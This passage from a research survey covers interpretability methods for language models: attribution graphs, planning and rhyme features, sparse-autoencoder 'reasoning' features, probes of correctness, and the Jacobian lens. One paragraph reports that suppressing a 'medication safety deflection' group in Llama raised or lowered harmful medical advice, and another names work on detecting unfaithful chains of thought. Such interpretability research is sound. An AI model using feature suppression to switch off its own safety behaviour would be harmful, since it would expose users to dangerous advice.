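The role of an arithmetic feature can also change. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted "9" as an answer, but they also fed later features that used 9 as an intermediate result. Features that recognized the type of expression helped to determine which effect was stronger. A label such as "4 + 5" would be the same in both roles.

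Features that represent sounds are also difficult to label. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent the rhyme "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. The top tokens for these features are often fragments of words with several spellings, so a labeller would have to think about pronunciation. The researchers' own rule for finding such features missed many of them.

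Models may also differ in whether they reuse word features for planning. *What's the plan?* (2026), by Maar, Paperno and colleagues, describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It also tends to be active on the line break after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, where a plan would be useful, but not after the second line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the same words but not to the line break. A label based on those words would be just as accurate for the Llama feature, but checking that feature at the line break would not reveal a plan. Llama may represent the plan in another feature, or may not form one there.

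Some states that track progress are easy to name. In Qwen-3's couplets, "near the end of a line" features become active partway through the second line and make the model attend to the end of the first, where it picks up the rhyme. Researchers could name these features from text because lines of verse have visible endings and fairly regular lengths. Most steps in a proof or a long calculation have no such marker.

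### How often the method finds anything

These examples are successes that the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph can fail even when its labels are correct, because important steps can pass through attention or the error terms, so the failure rate doesn't show how many labels were wrong. A graph with no visible plan is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

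Other models also handle the same task differently. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as a plan for a later word only if its direction promoted that word when projected onto the vocabulary. Suppressing the feature early also had to change the next token, change at least one token between that and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the researchers concluded that Gemma had improvised the rhyme.

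The researchers also tested 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, and classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised and 36 as neither. In one planned case, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. It wrote a comma partly because of features for the "1" that would later select that item. When they suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket and never sorted by the second item.

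The first condition assumes that a plan points towards its word in the vocabulary, so the test would miss a plan that later layers have to decode. The test may also count some features that are not plans. In another task, the earliest supposed plan for a "2" was a first-layer feature more than 160 tokens before the formula containing the "2". A first-layer feature can draw on very little of the context, and suppressing it might disrupt the answer in ways unrelated to planning.

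Model size probably explains some of the difference between Gemma and Claude. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity and measured how much more accurate they were at the line break than at the first token of the new line. In the Gemma-3 family, this gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. This evidence comes only from probes, but it fits Hanna and Ameisen's causal results on larger Qwen models. Gemma's improvised rhyme therefore counts against premise 2 in small models, where there may be few plans for labels to miss, but it is poor evidence about the largest models.

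### Labels that include the circuit

If a feature's role comes from the graph, a labeller could also use the graph as evidence. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces CircuitLens, which finds the earlier tokens that helped to activate a feature and the later tokens that the feature influenced, and hides the rest of the text from the labelling model. It also groups the passages by the parts of the model that contributed to each activation, so that the labeller can describe each of a feature's uses separately.

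One feature in the middle of Gemma 2 2B was active on things with no obvious connection. The traced tokens showed that the text had either mentioned each of them before or introduced it with a word such as "the", "this" or "former". The feature represented a relation between two parts of the text, which the active tokens alone did not reveal. Another feature, in layer 21, was active on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly helped produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

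CircuitLens labels made from 24 million tokens were competitive with ordinary labels made from 2.3 billion, and sometimes better. But every method did badly on a test of whether changing a feature's activation moved the output in the direction its label described. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this is because changing a single transcoder feature rarely has a large effect, and suggest testing groups of features instead.

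Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, label groups of neurons without using ordinary activating examples. For a neuron with activation $m$, they calculate how much each input token $x_i$ contributed to it and how much it contributed to the score $y_j$ of each possible next token:

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

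Some researchers argue that the usual evidence for labelling a feature has a "locality bias", because relying on it means assuming that a feature can be described by what happens at the token where it is active. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. This is a problem for any labeller that sees only short passages.

On groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit, automatic labels for the inputs scored 0.77, about the same as a human expert's 0.78. For the effects on the output, the automatic labels scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The automatic labels had an advantage because each was selected from 20 attempts for scoring highest on the same measure.

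A harder test used a prompt that made Llama give harmful medical advice in 28% of responses. Suppressing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. Two other labels also correctly identified the subject as medication, but suppressing their groups had the opposite effect from what the labels suggested. Suppressing "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful advice to zero, and suppressing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%.

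*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), by Birardi and Paulo, tests the features from a graph on several short, related prompts and sorts them into four roles by where they are active. For example, a feature that is active only on words such as "is" gets its label from the answer that follows. This method requires prompts designed for the question at hand, like the 10,000 sums used to identify the addition feature.

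### Graphs for chains of thought

An attribution graph explains one token, while a chain of thought may contain thousands. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) made a separate graph for each written step of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions. They then trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps without feature labels, using properties of the graphs such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected.

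On arithmetic problems, the classifier ranked a wrong step above a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. On school maths word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. The patterns were specific to the task, and a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on the word problems.

Labels helped the researchers correct a mistake in Llama's arithmetic. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out that 5 + 9 is 14, then multiplied by 7 before adding 7. The graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. "Multiplication" described the feature's content well, but the researchers could not have learned from the label that the model was multiplying at the wrong time.

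*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a chain of thought and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. This makes longer texts more manageable, but the graphs leave out any state that matters only at tokens that were not traced. Zhao and colleagues avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking would make individual steps harder to study, but features for doubt, checking and changes of approach should be easiest to find in those models.

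## Whether features found in reasoning models track reasoning

Several teams have looked in reasoning models for features that represent doubt, checking and changes of approach, and most report finding some. Such features are hard to distinguish from ones that respond only to words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

### Features chosen by reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied R1-Llama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger model R1. They began with vocabulary. They compared how often each word occurs in R1's chains of thought and in ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, dropped words that are common in books, and kept ten that seemed to mark uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then scored each SAE feature by how much of its activity falls near those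 words:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

$\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average activation from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. The exponent $\alpha$, set to 0.7, controls how heavily the score penalizes a feature that is active around only a few of the words.

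The researchers read the activating examples and promoted tokens of the 200 highest-scoring features, out of 65,536, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. GPT-4o then described what each feature did, based on text that the model generated under steering. It gave all but five a reasoning-related function, such as self-correction or checking numbers.

Steering one feature also raised the score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is only four more of the 30 problems. Steering another made the chains of thought 14% to 21% longer on three benchmarks. Gains on MATH-500 were at most about two points and are probably overestimates, because the team had used the same test to pick the features. The published table compares steering only with no steering, so it doesn't show whether steering along a random direction would have done as well.

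Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model's activity on ordinary text, then continued training it with the reasoning model, R1's chains of thought, or both. They counted a feature as present if one of the new SAE's features pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

| Model and text behind the SAE | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
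| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51% to 60% |

The 4% is the most informative figure, because the base model was given the same kind of text and the SAE still found almost none of the features. But the table only shows what is in each SAE's dictionary, which is not the same as what the model can represent. The SAE in the last row also had the most in common with the one that defined the 46 features, so it should be the best match regardless of what those features represent. Galichin and colleagues add that the cutoff would miss a feature whose direction had rotated during training.

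### Steering that works only after a stock phrase

*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs that the interpretability company Goodfire trained on R1 itself, a model with 671 billion parameters. Steering failed when the team started it at the first token of the chain of thought. It worked only after the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". From that point, for example, the team could use a division feature to change how R1 handled "What is 1024 times 2?"

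More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that the model processes the opening as if it were part of the prompt. Some indirect evidence supports this. Models usually have a few tokens with unusually strong activations at the very start of a response, but in R1 these appeared near the end of the stock opening.

Goodfire also found that when it steered some features too strongly, including one for answering quickly, R1 went back to its original behavior before its output became incoherent. Goodfire hypothesizes that reasoning training makes a model better at detecting and correcting a disturbed internal state, but the company had not studied either effect systematically.

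These results make it harder to check labels by steering. A researcher who steered the division feature too early would see no change and might reject a correct label. One who steered "answer quickly" too hard might make the same mistake.

### Internal states just before "wait"

A crosscoder works like an SAE but breaks down the vectors of two models together, with one shared list of features. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained crosscoders on R1-Llama and its base model. If $a^{B}$ and $a^{R}$ are the base and reasoning models' vectors at the same token, the crosscoder computes

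$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{B}a^{B} + W_{\text{enc}}^{R}a^{R} + b\big), \qquad \hat{a}^{B} = W_{\text{dec}}^{B}f + b^{B}, \qquad \hat{a}^{R} = W_{\text{dec}}^{R}f + b^{R}.$$

Each feature has a single activation in $f$ but a separate direction in each model. If the direction is long in the reasoning model and almost zero in the base model, the feature probably exists only in the reasoning model.

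The team cut off 620 chains of thought just before the first "wait" and asked which features at the last remaining token made the word more or less likely. They used gradients to estimate how much ablating each of 32,768 features would change the total probability of the various spellings of "wait", because ablating the features one at a time would have taken too long. They then examined the 50 features that promoted "wait" most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

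The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "But". When the researchers strengthened them, many made the model write "wait wait wait", and the researchers' best guess is that these features just help produce the word. Some of the suppressing features were active where the model restarted or wrapped up its reasoning, such as on the full stop that ended a line of thought. On a problem that asked for three primes that add up to 100, steering different features made the model return to its original approach, repeat that it did not know, or bring up unrelated news.

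These effects matched the activating examples for many features, which is a success for text-based labels. But the examples come from a single prompt, and making a model write as if it were rethinking doesn't make it reason better. On 100 maths problems, steering each of four selected features made solutions 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed within three points of the original 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth.

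### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to make such features fail. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
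- Its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

The researchers tested six models. The main experiments used two Gemma 3 models and R1-Llama, with the SAE that Galichin's team had trained. The reasoning text came from two collections of chains of thought, one about hard maths problems and one about general questions. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large general text collection. The researchers took 1,000 texts from each source, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text.

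They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations on reasoning text and on other text, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

They kept the 100 highest-ranked features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. The average $d$ of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well. But in the Gemma models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. A feature that tracked reasoning in general should have ranked highly on both.

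### Adding a few words to ordinary text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most activated each candidate feature and inserted them into ordinary text. They usually used three tokens, placed either at the start, throughout the passage, or in place of existing words. They also tried pairs and triples of tokens, and tokens together with the words that often precede them. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and kept the strongest effect for each feature.

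In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded. Including eight further runs with other models or other ways of ranking features widened the range to 43% to 96%.

These figures count every feature with a $d$ of at least 0.2, a small effect. Large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8, occur for 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations and for fewer than 10% in the two Gemma 2 models. So a few words can strongly activate many of the candidates, but not most of them in every model.

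The team also reports that injection raised average activation to the level of real reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the average rose from 417 to 550, compared with 558 on maths reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on the same reasoning text. A few very strong responses probably account for much of the match between the averages.

An inserted word can also change what a passage means. "Wait" at the start of a sentence may seem to begin a retraction, so a feature that represents retractions could respond to it. Putting tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of features in the one configuration where the team compared the methods.

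### Which layers depend least on particular words

Ma and colleagues focused on middle-to-late layers, where they thought genuine reasoning features were most likely to appear. To check this choice, they measured token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from the 30 tokens that activate it most. In Gemma 3 4B, token concentration was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. This fits the dips in label scores that He and colleagues found halfway through two Gemma 2 models.

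However, features with low concentration could still respond to injected tokens. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, the candidates from the maths collection had the lowest average concentration in the main experiments, 40%, yet 90 of the 100 responded. A feature that is active on many different words may still need only one of them to activate.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some features did not respond to injected words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each main configuration, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Given a feature's top tokens and passages, Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature, and reworded the top passages to keep the reasoning but avoid activating the feature.

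The thresholds were strict. A text counted as a false alarm only if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on reasoning text, and as a miss only if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

None of the 248 features passed, nor did any tested in the eight further runs. One feature in Gemma 3 4B had been active on a passage in which the writer planned how to subtract 4 stickers from 7. It was inactive on a rewording that kept the subtraction but left out "I need to", and strongly active on a first-person account of filtering a colony's water supply that used words such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". Gemini classified the feature as detecting a style of writing.

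This is good evidence against the label "arithmetic reasoning", but some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. One "non-reasoning" text was about packing china, and its writer needs to wrap the plates separately, will first cushion the cups, and so on. That is a plan, so a feature for planning steps should be active on it. Some of the rewordings also replace a person working through a problem with a summary of the solution. If a feature tracked the decision about what to do next, the rewording would have removed that decision. Gemini also made the final classification, so the result depended on how it separated reasoning from non-reasoning.

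The steering results are weak evidence either way. The team strengthened three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, with substantial drops for two of the features. None of the three improved the score on AIME. Galichin and colleagues had seen gains, but they used a different model and chose their features partly for their effect on accuracy.

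### Why an SAE might keep the word and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. Suppose that a vector from a chain of thought has two parts:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that is always the same, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ directions, all at right angles to one another and to $v_1$. Suppose also that the SAE has one feature for each direction, so it could reproduce $h$ perfectly without a penalty for using features.

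With the usual penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the coefficients, the best coefficient for a component of size $x$ is

$$z = \text{sign}(x)\,\max\left(|x| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right).$$

The penalty therefore shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that are smaller than that. A large, stable cue survives. The varied part may be just as large in total, but it consists of many small components, and most of them disappear. The theorem puts a limit on how much can remain:

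$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert^2\right] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the varied part have the same average squared length, and let $\lambda = 0.4$, so that the penalty takes 0.2 from each component. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared length. How much of the varied part remains depends on the number of directions it covers:

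| Directions in the varied part | Typical size of each component | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | less than 0.001% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of coefficients instead of using a penalty.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that reasoning has nothing in common from case to case except the cue. If all moments of doubt shared a second direction, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the SAE could keep it. A real SAE also learns its directions during training, so it could learn one for a combination that occurs often. The team presents the theorem as motivation for the experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

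### Objections to the test

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict because it excludes features that respond partly to a word and partly to the reasoning, and that such mixed features may exist. They also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features or stored in a form that no single direction captures. Their results are therefore evidence against labelling a single SAE feature "reasoning", but not against finding reasoning in the model's activity as a whole.

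Defining reasoning features by their activity on reasoning in general may also be a mistake, because a single feature is unlikely to be active on every kind of reasoning. A feature for "the last step is probably wrong" would be inactive during most good reasoning, so the initial ranking might well miss it. The study did not test for specific states like this one.

Another objection, which the team does not list among its limitations, is that the models were reading short excerpts from existing chains of thought, not solving problems. Reading does not in itself change the vectors, but the excerpts can leave out necessary context. In 64 tokens, a model may see "So the total is 427" without the sum, and then no internal state could reflect that 427 is wrong. The text also came from another source, so it may not contain the choices the models would have made themselves.

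The study shows that comparing reasoning text with ordinary text is a poor way to find reasoning features, and that labels based on the comparison need testing. This gives limited support to premise 3, the claim that activating texts share nothing that reveals the state. The texts did share something obvious, but it was misleading. It is still unknown whether the models had states for doubt or progress that a better search would have found.

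### Meanings that change during a chain of thought

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of vocabulary by giving familiar actions and relations misleading names. They tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on block-stacking puzzles. In the disguised version, "pick up" might become "attack", and "on top of" might become "craves". The rules stay the same, but the model has to work out what each word means. It solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with the first set of disguised names. It wrote an average of about 16,000 tokens for each puzzle in that disguised set.

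The team made 15 sets of names and collected the vectors at each action word as the model reasoned. They subtracted from each vector the average for all actions under the same set of names, leaving what was distinctive about that action. If the model was learning the rules, the vectors for "attack" under one set of names should come to resemble those for the equivalent word under another set. They did, and the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

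To test whether this change helped, the researchers took vectors from later in successful solutions and mixed them into the model's activity early in new puzzles. Accuracy rose by only a few points on average, though by up to ten for some sets of names. Vectors averaged over all sets of names worked better than those from the same set, which suggests that the useful part was the action's place in the puzzle and not the word. Random vectors also helped in early layers, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings, but the learned vectors did much better than random ones from layer 20 onwards.

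This case is difficult for labels drawn from ordinary text. A labeller who saw "attack" marked in those passages would write "attack" or "violence", even though the vector at that word was coming to represent lifting a block. The reuse of familiar features, which worked well for "rabbit" and "Texas", may not solve this problem. Even in the ordinary puzzles, the vectors for the undisguised actions started with almost no similarity to the shared ones and moved closer to them only as the model reasoned. The team did not break these vectors down with an SAE, so some of the features involved might still have accurate labels.

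The change also occurs without reasoning training. When QwQ's base model read the same chains of thought, its vectors changed in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mainly teaches the model to write text long enough for the change to happen. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Galichin's table, in which the base model seemed to lack reasoning features, but the two studies measured different things.

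### Comparing thinking with answering directly

Another way to avoid choosing features by vocabulary is to choose the most active ones. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The model solved maths problems either with a chain of thought or with the space for one left empty. The team trained a separate SAE for each mode and summed each feature's activation over all tokens.

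With a chain of thought, one feature dominated. The researchers called it a "reasoning monitor" because it was active on phrases such as "Wait, let's see" and on a remark that an approach wasn't working. They based the name on this text, although they had not used text to select the feature. It was also active in the middle of routine calculations. Its average activation was 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones, whereas one might expect a feature that monitored reasoning to be more active on harder problems.

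The team then suppressed the three features with the highest totals on easy problems, one at a time. Suppressing the "reasoning monitor" reduced words such as "wait" and "maybe" by 19 per 1,000 tokens, as its name would suggest. But it also made the output about five times as long, and only 10% of answers kept the required format. Suppressing another of the three increased the reasoning words by 34 per 1,000 tokens, and none of the answers kept the format.

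The suppression test is weak evidence that these features are "reasoning monitors", though the name may be correct. Suppressing them clearly affects the model's output, but suppressing any very active feature might disrupt it, and the experiment has no comparison with equally active features unrelated to reasoning. It also measured words, length and formatting, not whether the answers were right.

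### Predicting whether a step is correct

A chain of thought proceeds in steps, but an SAE usually describes one token at a time. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on whole steps. Its encoder, which starts as a copy of a small language model, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses them into a sparse list of features. A decoder then has to reconstruct the current step from those features, the problem and the earlier steps. Because the decoder already has this context, the features need to contain only what the current step adds.

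The researchers then trained classifiers on these features. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the classifiers labelled 79% to 81% of steps correctly, compared with 70% for always giving the more common answer. A classifier trained on an ordinary SAE's features reached 74% when it could use all the tokens in a step. On the harder problems in MATH-500, the ordinary SAE's features did at least as well, with 87% compared with 83% to 86%.

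That result is more useful than the new method for the question of labels. The classifier used many features together and needed no labels. If an ordinary SAE's features jointly carry information about whether a step is right, correctness could be spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues said was possible.

Yang and colleagues go further and suggest that models' internal states partly encode whether a step is correct before the models write it. Their experiment can't show this, because the encoder reads the finished step. The encoder may also have learned during its own training to pick out information that the original language model doesn't use.

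Features that track good reasoning are also easy to confuse with features that track a finished answer. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning. A small set of features separated the two groups well. But 99% of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and the typical high-reward solution was more than twice as long.

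A classifier that saw only the words of the solutions ranked a good one above a bad one 75% of the time on new examples. A classifier given only the length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning had ended did so about 70% of the time, though this varied a lot between runs. An SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate good solutions from bad ones at all. Nagilla and colleagues trained their own SAE for only 500 steps, so its results are weak evidence about what a better one might find. Any study of "correctness features" should still include their comparison with a text-only classifier.

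### What a probe can show

The strongest evidence that models track their own reasoning comes from probes. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activity of reasoning models at the points where a chain of thought reaches an intermediate answer. The probes predicted with high accuracy whether the answer was right, and their confidence scores closely matched how often they were correct. They could also predict this before the model had finished working out the answer, which answers part of the objection to the step-level study.

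When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as a probe rated an answer as very likely correct, the models generated 24% fewer tokens and performed just as well. Without this cutoff, the models kept reasoning after reaching a correct answer, so they weren't making full use of information that a simple classifier could extract.

The probes show that the signal is present, but not what the model does with it. To find out, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the model stopped earlier or checked its answer more often.

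A probe could also predict correctness by recognising easy problems, which a model usually gets right. Researchers could test for this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. They could also give a second classifier only surface cues such as length and position, as the 2026 study of important reasoning steps did.

A probe has a clear advantage over an SAE label for finding out whether a model doubts its answer, because nobody has to recognise doubt in a list of passages. But the researcher has to supply labelled examples, which is possible when the label is whether a sum is correct. It is much harder when the label is whether the model has a plan it hasn't written down, because nobody knows which examples contain one.

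## Unspoken concepts read with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an internal state disposes the model to say, either next or later on. Because it takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary, it needs neither the labelled examples that a probe requires nor texts that activate the state. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare the states it reads to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious thought in people. That comparison matters less for the question of labels than whether the lens can name plans and intermediate results, and how much of a model's activity it covers.

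### An average over many contexts

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer. The J-lens corrects for the layers in between. If a researcher changes the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ very slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. For small changes, the shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues calculated Jacobians on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and averaged them over passages and positions:

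$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{passage},\;t,\;t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix for each layer. To read a state, they multiply it by that matrix and then apply the model's usual final step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the readout is the highest-scoring tokens. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

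The averaging matters because the same state can have different effects in different contexts. In this example with invented numbers, a researcher nudges a state slightly in a "spider" direction and records how much the scores of three words rise.

| What the model is about to do | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Say how many legs it has | 1 | 5 | 0 |
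| Say where it lives | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mention the animal again later | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

In the second context alone, the direction seems to stand for "eight", because that is what the model is using it for. Averaging across contexts brings out "spider". So the J-lens is designed to read a state's content, not its role in any one context. Text-based labels also describe content, but the J-lens infers it from the state's effects.

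Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. His *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) explains why later words matter too. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before the text shows which ones will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens.

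The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, so it tends to skip to the answer. On one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onward. Across six sets of prompts with a known unstated step, the J-lens found that step more reliably than the tuned lens or the logit lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and larger on rhymes and arithmetic.

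### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a large enough combination of these vectors could typically reproduce any state at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that a small number of J-lens vectors can produce without negative weights:

$$h_J = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

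Here $v_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $k$ is usually 25 or less. If a model had only two dimensions and $k$ were 1, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, one for each token, and most of the plane would lie outside it.

Any real state can be split into a J-space part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. Researchers can then measure how large the J-space part is and test what happens when they change only that part.

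### Intermediate results in order

In the clearest example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 and wrote no working. The J-lens showed none of the values 21, 42 and 49 in the first third of the model. After that, they reached the top of the lens's list in the order of the calculation.

| Value | Step | Depth at which it first tops the list | Depth at which changing it changes the answer |
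|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | About 71% | About 71% |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | About 79% | About 79% |
| 49 | 42 + 7 | Last few layers | Last few layers |

The figures in the last column come from a test that did not use the J-lens. The researchers averaged the model's vectors over many prompts in which the first sum was, say, 30, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Nanda considers the agreement between the two methods strong evidence that the readouts are not an accident. He also points out that the team sampled only some of the layers, so the steps may overlap more than they appear to in the table. The sampled layers are about four percentage points apart, so 21 and 42 appear only two samples apart.

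Gurnee and colleagues also swapped numbers in Sonnet 4.5's J-space. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favor 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favor 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The inserted number would have the same label both times, but later layers used it differently, and only the swaps revealed its role in each case.

Even in this example, the lens shows only part of the calculation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and then put the result there. The 2 never appeared as its own concept, but "doubled" did, and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70.

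Nanda's team could not reproduce the arithmetic result on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda suggests that experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities may explain the failure. Another possible reason is the vocabulary, because many models split numbers into single digits, and the lens can't list 21 if the vocabulary has no token for it.

### Swapping one concept for another

The same kind of swap works for facts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To replace the spider with an ant, the researchers measure how much of each J-lens vector the state contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else alone. If $V$ holds the two vectors side by side and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, then

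$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". After the swap, the model answers "6".

On 50 two-step prompts of this kind, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative made the matching answer the model's first choice in 70% of trials for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These rates are high for an edit to two directions, but they also mean that the lens missed at least part of the relevant state in 30% to 46% of trials, even though the questions were short and had a known middle step.

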